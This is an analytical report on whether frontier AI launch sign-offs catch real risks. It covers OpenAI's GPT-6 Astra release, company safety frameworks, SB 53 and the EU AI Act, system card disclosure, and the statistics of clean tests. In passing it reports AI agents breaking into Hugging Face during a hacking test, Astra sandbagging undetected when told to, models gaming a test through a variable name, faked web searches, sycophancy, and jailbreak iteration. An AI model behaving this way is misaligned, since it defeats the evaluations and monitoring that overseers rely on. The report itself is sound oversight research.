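# Whether checklist-style launch sign-offs for AI models catch the risks that materialize

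## What a launch sign-off is and three ways to check one

A launch sign-off is the formal decision that an AI model has met its developer's conditions for release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, make this decision each time they launch one. Their staff test the model for dangerous abilities, add protections where the results show a need, and give the evidence to the people who can approve, delay or restrict the launch. Along with the model, the company publishes a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, called a system card or model card.

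Most of the conditions come from a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy versions, dates its first policy to 19 September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number had more than doubled within the year. Laws such as California's SB 53 now refer to these frameworks, which companies keep revising. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4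 by July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the launch is a good example because the company published more than usual about the weeks before it. OpenAI was working under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI has set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards once a model reaches them. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as a filter, an access limit, monitoring, or security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly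 increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Severe harm here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

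The procedure begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a review by outside experts or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways this release could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

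The group then makes a recommendation on "whether it's safe enough to deploy", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision and is the only check in the chain that management does not appoint.

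Astra triggered this process early. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI was already dealing with an incident, meaning an event in which a model caused harm or behaved in a way its developer did not intend and that could have caused harm. During a hacking test run by OpenAI, AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the Astra results as the company's reasons for strengthening its monitoring and containment.

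By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

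OpenAI had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development and release to work on safeguards. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) for hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It also built a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra attacked them in none. On this basis, OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release.

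The model was released two days later. The one clearly unfavourable finding in OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), is that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring and that the model could underperform undetected when testers told it to. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists post-launch corrections through September, including a warning that the absence of observed failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

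In such a process, a company approves a model together with its safeguards and intended users. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 5.1 models describes releasing a single model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser ones.

### Existence, execution and adequacy

Reviewers can check a sign-off like Astra's in three ways. An existence check determines whether a required test, document or procedure is there. An execution check determines whether people carried out the procedure as described. An adequacy check determines whether the procedure addresses the ways harm would occur.

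Existence is the easiest to check, since the published documents are often sufficient. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks is a check of this kind. All twelve contain deployment safeguards, for example, and nine contain conditions for halting a deployment.

Execution is harder to check because the evidence is in a company's internal records, and most of what outsiders know comes from companies' own admissions. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. A larger lapse came to light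 in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic had the filters, so a reviewer who checked only whether they existed would have missed the lapse.

Astra also raises a question of execution, namely whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large run, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. This may well satisfy the rule, particularly as OpenAI did not announce its finding that Astra was Critical until 1 September, but confirming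 it would require knowing what safeguards the company had specified, and when.

Adequacy is a matter of judgment, and competent people can disagree about it. A reviewer needs some account of how the harm would happen before asking whether the test or safeguard would interrupt it. The Safeguards Report, with its list of routes to harm and the measures matched to each, is an attempt to build this question into the procedure. (A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, goes further in the same direction; OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats it as something the company is still working towards.)

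The three checks can give very different results for the same sign-off. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and its launch condition on self-harm requires staff to test the model on 1,000 messages in which a user mentions suicide. At least 99 per cent of the replies must be safe, and a helpline number must appear beneath them. The launch file contains a test report with a score of 99.4 per cent, a screenshot of the helpline notice and a reviewer's signature, so the sign-off passes the existence check. An auditor then finds in the logs that staff tested the version due for release, used all 1,000 messages and graded the replies by the written rules. The auditor repeats a hundred of the tests and the grades agree, so the sign-off also passes the execution check.

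Suppose a man who has lost his job talks to the chatbot every night for three weeks. He never mentions suicide. He writes that he is tired, then that he is a burden, then that his family would be better off without him. The developer has trained the chatbot to be warm and agreeable, and it keeps telling him that his feelings make sense. Few of its replies would look alarming on their own, but together they encourage a belief that puts his life at risk. Nothing in the conversation resembles the 1,000 test messages, so the helpline notice never appears and the score of 99.4 per cent has no bearing on his case. The sign-off fails the adequacy check, and the developer could have found this out before the launch, without any logs, by asking how a chatbot might harm a distressed person.

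A better test is possible here. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. It also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Even these tests might miss a slow decline over three weeks if the test conversations are too short or too unlike real ones. A yes-or-no form captures this poorly, partly because tests can be more or less adequate.

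### Coverage, detection and response

Companies have promised more from launch sign-offs than critics describe, which is a company confirming that the tests, reports and signatures are in the file and then shipping the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, points out that Anthropic's first policy contained procedural commitments, such as appointing a responsible officer, and a substantive one, to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. OpenAI likewise warns readers not to take its sample safeguards as a "definitive checklist". Still, a company can promise to check whether its protections are adequate and then do a less thorough check when a launch is near, and Bengio and colleagues found it often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. The extent to which sign-offs check only that the documents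 exist is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ by company or risk. The question is easier to investigate in three parts.

Coverage is whether the list includes the risk. OpenAI lists an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 the company removed persuasion, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that usage rules and investigations of misuse would address it instead. METR's comparison shows that Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, so companies looking at much the same technology have chosen different risks to list. One argument for a short list is that it keeps attention on the worst outcomes, but it also leaves out smaller harms. The death of one chatbot user, for example, falls far below OpenAI's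 threshold for severe harm. The company does test for self-harm, as the Astra card shows, but outside the system of thresholds and reports that governs the tracked risks. Researchers can study coverage by comparing the lists with what later went wrong.

Detection is whether the test finds a risk that is on the list. The invented chatbot's developer failed here because it listed self-harm but tested for it with the wrong messages. Real tests are indirect too, and their results can depend on how they are scored. One of Astra's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI cautiously counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. A company that reported only the raw score could have recorded the test as a pass.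 OpenAI used the higher score and, with two of the three other tests in the group also above their thresholds, treated Astra as High in biology.

Response is whether a warning changes the launch decision. A company can have the right list and a sensitive test and still launch unchanged and on schedule, so the evidence to look for is a launch that someone delayed, restricted or cancelled because of a test result. Astra is one example. The August finding led to delays, stronger safeguards and limited access, although the model was on general release within four weeks of the first announcement. Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the reason was that safety and security measures had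 to keep up with the pace of development. That concern is broader than a bad score on one test, so Astra is the clearer case of a test result changing a launch.

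## What published safety frameworks require before release

A frontier safety framework can commit a company to a specific action, such as running a particular test, or to a broad goal, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. Outsiders can often confirm from the system card that a company ran the test. To confirm that the risk is acceptable, they would have to know what the company counts as acceptable and see the evidence it relied on. OpenAI, which now has two frameworks in force, makes both kinds of commitment.

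### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI approved Astra under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. By then it also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap heavily. For example, both reserve their highest level of hacking ability for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

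The frameworks differ in the harms they cover. The Preparedness Framework covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, while the governance framework includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The governance framework also adds manipulation and loss of control, where loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

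| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Existence |
| What triggers a safeguard | A High or Critical capability threshold | A higher risk tier, or remaining risk above "acceptable levels" | Execution for the tests, adequacy for the judgment |
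| Who signs | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse the decision | The same people; the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees risk for EU purposes | Existence for the roles, execution for the decision |
| Must outsiders take part? | No; OpenAI decides whether a launch needs them | No; OpenAI "may" ask for their views | Existence |
| If a condition is unmet | No release of a High model without sufficient safeguards; no further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | No deployment until further measures reduce the risk enough | Execution for the halt, adequacy for the safeguards |

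A listed risk can have little influence on a launch. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 and now includes manipulation in the list it wrote for regulators. A reviewer who only compared lists would mark manipulation as covered, but the governance framework sets no level of manipulative ability at which a launch has to wait. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since an influence campaign involves many accounts and a real audience.

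Some capability thresholds are also easier to verify than others. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and experts can disagree about what is meaningful. One sign of Critical ability in AI self-improvement is more exact, requiring the model to bring about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the company would have had the dangerous ability for months before it could confirm the result.

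An auditor can check whether staff carried out many of the steps in between, such as running the automated tests. For each safeguard, staff must also choose a measure of how well it works and a score it has to reach. OpenAI's examples of these measures include how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. The framework doesn't include the required scores, so an auditor could confirm that a safeguard met OpenAI's target without knowing whether the target was strict enough.

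The rule for halting work on a Critical model is weaker than it appears, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards. The 2025 text gives examples of safeguards only for High models and does not define the standard for Critical ones, though a separate sentence does require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before it declared Astra Critical, OpenAI still described that update as future work.

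Even so, the rule contributed to Astra's delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A vague rule can still give people inside a company grounds to insist on a delay, although outsiders will struggle to tell whether the delay was long enough.

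OpenAI's rule for security alerts during training and testing is more precise than its launch conditions, and easier to verify than any of them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up monitoring that pages staff when a model in training or testing seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could check this by comparing the times of alerts and pauses.

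OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders could see the announcement, but OpenAI would again be the one judging overall risk.

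### Other companies' rules

Other companies have divided the work differently. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The versions it covers date from early 2025 or before, and at least Anthropic has revised its policy several times since, so they are better evidence of how such policies can be designed than of the current rules.

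Under Anthropic's policy of March 2025, staff had to write a report arguing that a model was still far enough below each capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, if no automated test reaches its warning score, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further. Anthropic's policy gave reviewers an argument to check for adequacy even when test results were reassuring, which is when a company is most likely to skip such a check.

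Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly required a company governance body to review any model that had reached a threshold before its general release, and to find the safety case for each threshold reached adequate. The review was designed to test adequacy, but the reviewers worked for the company. Meta defined its thresholds by identifying the abilities that would let an attacker carry out a particular threat scenario. This ties each threshold to an account of how harm would happen, but it sets no thresholds for scenarios nobody thought of.

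The companies also differed on what they would do if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic promised to pause development if a model needed stronger protections than the company could provide. Its first policy also committed it to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic later dropped this commitment, which no other company in their review had made. Without it, the promise to pause is less credible, because a company that can't afford to stop has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough.

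### Scoring twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, it gives the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

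Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
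| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The 54 per cent is perhaps the study's most useful result. At least one AI company has already committed in writing to each practice behind it, which makes it harder to argue that better commitments are impossible. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can copy established arrangements such as internal audit. In risk analysis, the combined best practice reaches only 39 per cent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

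Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks they had not already identified. Their frameworks concentrate on familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and include no process for noticing new kinds of threats. Better tests can't solve this problem, because a company only tests for the risks on its list.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, stated as both a probability and a severity. A company could say that it will not release a model if the chance of the model contributing to 1,000 deaths in a year is more than one in a million. The companies instead used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. OpenAI's governance framework, which came out after the study, gives figures for severity, such as the 50 deaths, but no maximum probability. An outsider therefore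 can't tell whether a one per cent chance of such an incident would have stopped a launch.

Many commitments are also worded loosely enough that companies can avoid acting on them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. The conditions for halting a deployment that METR found in nine of twelve frameworks can therefore still leave a company free to proceed. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, as OpenAI's exception does. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, with each company citing the others to justify its own.

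Independent checks inside the companies were rare. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having a senior executive responsible for risk, but the median score was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own practice than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

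As its authors acknowledge, the study assessed only whether commitments were present, not how good they were, which is an important limitation. The study is itself a checklist and, in this report's terms, an existence check on documents. A company could raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing anything its staff do, and another could score badly while applying a thin policy with great care. The criteria come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and readers who doubt that AI companies should resemble nuclear operators will put less weight on the totals. The specific gaps, such as the missing risk tolerances, are easier to verify and don't depend on how anyone weights the criteria.

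### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and colleagues have a more basic objection. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but their views are their own. They argue that a framework should require a company to estimate the total risk of a course of action and stop if the risk outweighs the benefits. Existing frameworks instead list the dangers a company has thought of and guard against those. They think current science can't support the unstated assumption that everything left off the list is safe enough to ignore.

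They compare this with walking into a minefield. A company needs to avoid the risks it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it can't detect. They found that most of the frameworks tried to avoid detectable risks, some had started to improve detection, and almost none had a plan for risks the company couldn't detect.

Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not understand persuasion well enough. The same policy required Anthropic to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a threat is not evidence that the risk is low. To justify leaving persuasion out, Anthropic would have needed to argue that the chance of it causing a disaster was below a stated figure.

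Collman and colleagues argue that a poor test result may mean the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, so it shows only the least a model can do. They say several frameworks nonetheless treat measured ability as actual ability, and none makes enough allowance for tests that miss a real danger. They want companies to publish probabilities for both known and unknown risks, even where these are partly guesses, and cite NASA as an organisation that publishes estimates of catastrophic failure. Critics would no doubt attack the figures, but Collman and colleagues want them published so that others can challenge them.

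The usual reply to such criticism is that the field is young. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural when other industries have had decades to develop their methods, and that any framework at this stage will have shortcomings. Companies also present their frameworks as provisional. OpenAI calls its own a "living document" and reviews it at least once a year. OpenAI has also dealt with part of MIRI's criticism of the 2023 version. Under the 2025 version, it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Under its governance framework, it leaves a safety margin and may treat a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out, as it did with Astra in August.

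This answers the point about tests better than the point about unlisted risks. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable, so it can't track a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure. The company keeps a second list of less mature concerns, such as models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown, but these have no thresholds of their own that could hold up a launch. Companies can revise their frameworks, but this is only partly reassuring, because they have weakened commitments as well as strengthened them, and OpenAI did not finish its promised update before it had a Critical model. Even readers who don't share MIRI's view of superintelligence can accept the narrower conclusion that completing a framework's checks provides little information about risks outside its categories.

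### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. The duty to publish requires an existence check, and the fines could in principle lead to execution checks. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate". The law may encourage companies to promise less, because a definite commitment is easier to break.

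The EU requires companies to make more of an argument. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The public may see less than the regulator. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, is the public summary of a document the company prepares under the Code.

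For each model, OpenAI also writes a report on its risk assessment and safeguards. The governance framework requires a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. If something seriously undermines the reasoning, such as a major incident or a change in the model's abilities, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate. OpenAI still makes the launch decision itself, but this process comes closer to an adequacy check than anything in SB 53 as described above, because a regulator would be able to examine the company's reasoning as well as a record of completed steps.

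How well either law works will depend on whether anyone can verify what companies submit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. A year after the law passed, California still had to settle basic matters, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The report calls on the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's version could spread.

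Neither of OpenAI's frameworks requires it to bring in outsiders before a launch, but the company has begun to do more of this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement more easily than from a legal duty, so the value of these assessments will depend partly on what happens when an assessor finds something inconvenient.

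### How much a system card discloses

OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area, its reasons for releasing a major model and, for models above the High threshold, its safeguards. The company may shorten or remove details to protect safety or intellectual property. The Astra card provides much of this information, but its usefulness to readers varies by area.

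In the biology section, OpenAI is unusually open about how uncertain its thresholds are and admits that setting them is difficult. It introduced three new tests for Critical ability and based the thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, with some experimental data for one of them. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. On another, about which coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals, its best version scored 0.45 against 0.75. Both scores are well below the thresholds, though the thresholds might reasonably have been set elsewhere.

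OpenAI also explains why it retired an older biology test. The test asked a model to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, without revealing how many correct answers there were. Some versions of the model in training worked out that there was only one, because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". This flaw would not have been visible in a card that gave only scores. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI also replaced Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly.

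Changes to tests and scoring make it hard to follow progress from one card to the next. For Astra, OpenAI dropped the two automated tests it had used to assess High ability in cybersecurity, because recent models did too well on them to be told apart. It also changed the scoring on a test it kept. OpenAI had good reasons for these changes. It warns readers not to compare the new results with scores from earlier cards unless they appear in the same table, so readers largely depend on the comparisons it chooses to print.

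The card summarizes the internal Safeguards Report, leaving out details that could help attackers. The summary describes the main scenarios that worried OpenAI, including an attack on industrial control systems and a break-in at international financial institutions, so readers can ask whether an important scenario is missing. But outsiders would need the full report, on which the Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation, to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

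The card is most useful where it includes conflicting results. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own experts did. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. OpenAI rated the model Critical even though Irregular's result could have supported a lower rating. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the attacks while the flaws might remain unfixed, so outsiders can't yet repeat the test that decided the rating.

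## What a clean pre-release test can rule out

A clean test, in which a model does nothing harmful or dangerous, can still miss risks, as the conflicting tests of Astra's hacking ability showed. How much it can miss depends on which tasks the testers chose, how many trials they ran, and whether the model behaved as it would with real users.

### From a threat to a test score

Before a threat can affect a launch decision, someone has to imagine it, turn it into a scored task, run the task on the model and compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test shows how much this process can miss. It consists of messages from real conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved, in categories such as self-harm, extremism and sexual content. OpenAI uses the test for system cards and launch decisions, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating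 deployment* (2026).

Starting from real conversations protects OpenAI against the common mistake of imagining the wrong users. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that companies test general-purpose systems as if every user were a typical adult. In 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Testing teams are mostly adults in technical jobs, who may recognise manipulation where a child would see an ordinary conversation. Williams and Scurrell base their argument on a collection of incidents, which is better evidence that the blind spot exists than of how large it is.

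A test set of past failures can't include a new kind of failure. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer, a habit OpenAI calls calculator hacking. No earlier model had done this, so no test of earlier failures would have covered it. Similarly, OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025.

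Turning a harm into a task further narrows what a test covers. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. Testers can check from the output alone whether a model's statement is true. They need studies with human participants to learn whether people believe it, and studies of the wider systems in which people use the model to learn how it spreads. A company that measures only accuracy could report a good score on misinformation while knowing little about the harm. Challenging Prompts has a similar limit, since a test of replies about self-harm can't show what the user does after reading them.

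Staff should test the model with the same settings, tools and instructions as the version the public will get, because small differences can matter a great deal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment at OpenAI that underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking by a factor of 21. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their test set-up and the live product.

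The last step is to decide what counts as a good score. A Challenging Prompts score measures how a model handles unusually difficult messages, not how often ordinary users will see a failure. An obvious standard is the previous model's score. Williams and colleagues tested that comparison across several releases in the GPT-5 series and found 13 cases in which the real rate of a failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The test score changed in the same direction as the real rate in seven of them, about as often as expected by chance. Thirteen cases are few, and OpenAI chose these messages to put models under stress, which the test may do well. But a company would have had little basis for treating an improved score as a sign of fewer failures in use.

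### How many failures a clean test allows

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, the testers would see at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test.

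With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 10 million similar conversations would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test alone can't establish this.

The same formula gives the chance of missing a particular fault. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 3,000 trials all come out clean is (1 − 0.0001)^3,000, or about 74 per cent. The company would probably see no failures in the test, then about 1,000 in its first 10 million conversations.

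| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million conversations | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | Close to zero |

Companies can run many trials when a computer both runs and grades them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations per model, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations. But even this sample is small for the most severe harms. Testers would need 30 million clean trials to rule out, with the same confidence, a failure rate above one in 10 million conversations.

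The bound on the failure rate also depends on the grader. If an automated grader detects only half of the failures, 3,000 clean trials count as only 1,500, and the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. A fault that the grader can't detect at all will pass any number of trials.

Testers can find rare faults in far fewer trials by concentrating on conversations where a failure is more likely. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in a million, and only when the user asks about medication doses, which happens in one conversation in a thousand. The fault then occurs in one in a thousand of those conversations, so 3,000 trials about medication doses would find it about 95 per cent of the time. Testers using random conversations would need three million trials for the same chance. This is a strong reason to use deliberately difficult tests such as Challenging Prompts, particularly where the harm is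 severe, but someone has to guess correctly where the fault is.

### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Trials in a test suite are often not independent. A company might write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times, giving 3,000 trials. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the repeat runs add little information, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent (3/30) than to 0.1 per cent (3/3,000).

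Long tasks cause a different problem, because an AI agent working on software may use its tools hundreds of times before it finishes. Suppose 3,000 clean trials of single steps have shown that the failure rate per step is at most 0.1 per cent. If the steps were independent, a model at that limit would still fail at least once in about 18 per cent of 200-step tasks. In practice they aren't independent, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees and does next. Harm can also build up over many conversations, especially if the model remembers earlier ones. Williams and Scurrell argue that tests that judge replies by fixed rules can't detect harms such as emotional dependency, which develop over months.

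OpenAI ran into the problem with a model designed for long tasks. After incidents during internal use, it paused that use and wrote new tests based on the failures, reasoning that a test should match real tasks in kind and length. It found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging evidence for such tests, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had happened.

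Deliberate misuse violates both assumptions. If a jailbreak succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are likely to be better. Once they find wording that works, they can share it, and a failure that was rare in testing becomes common among the people most likely to cause harm.

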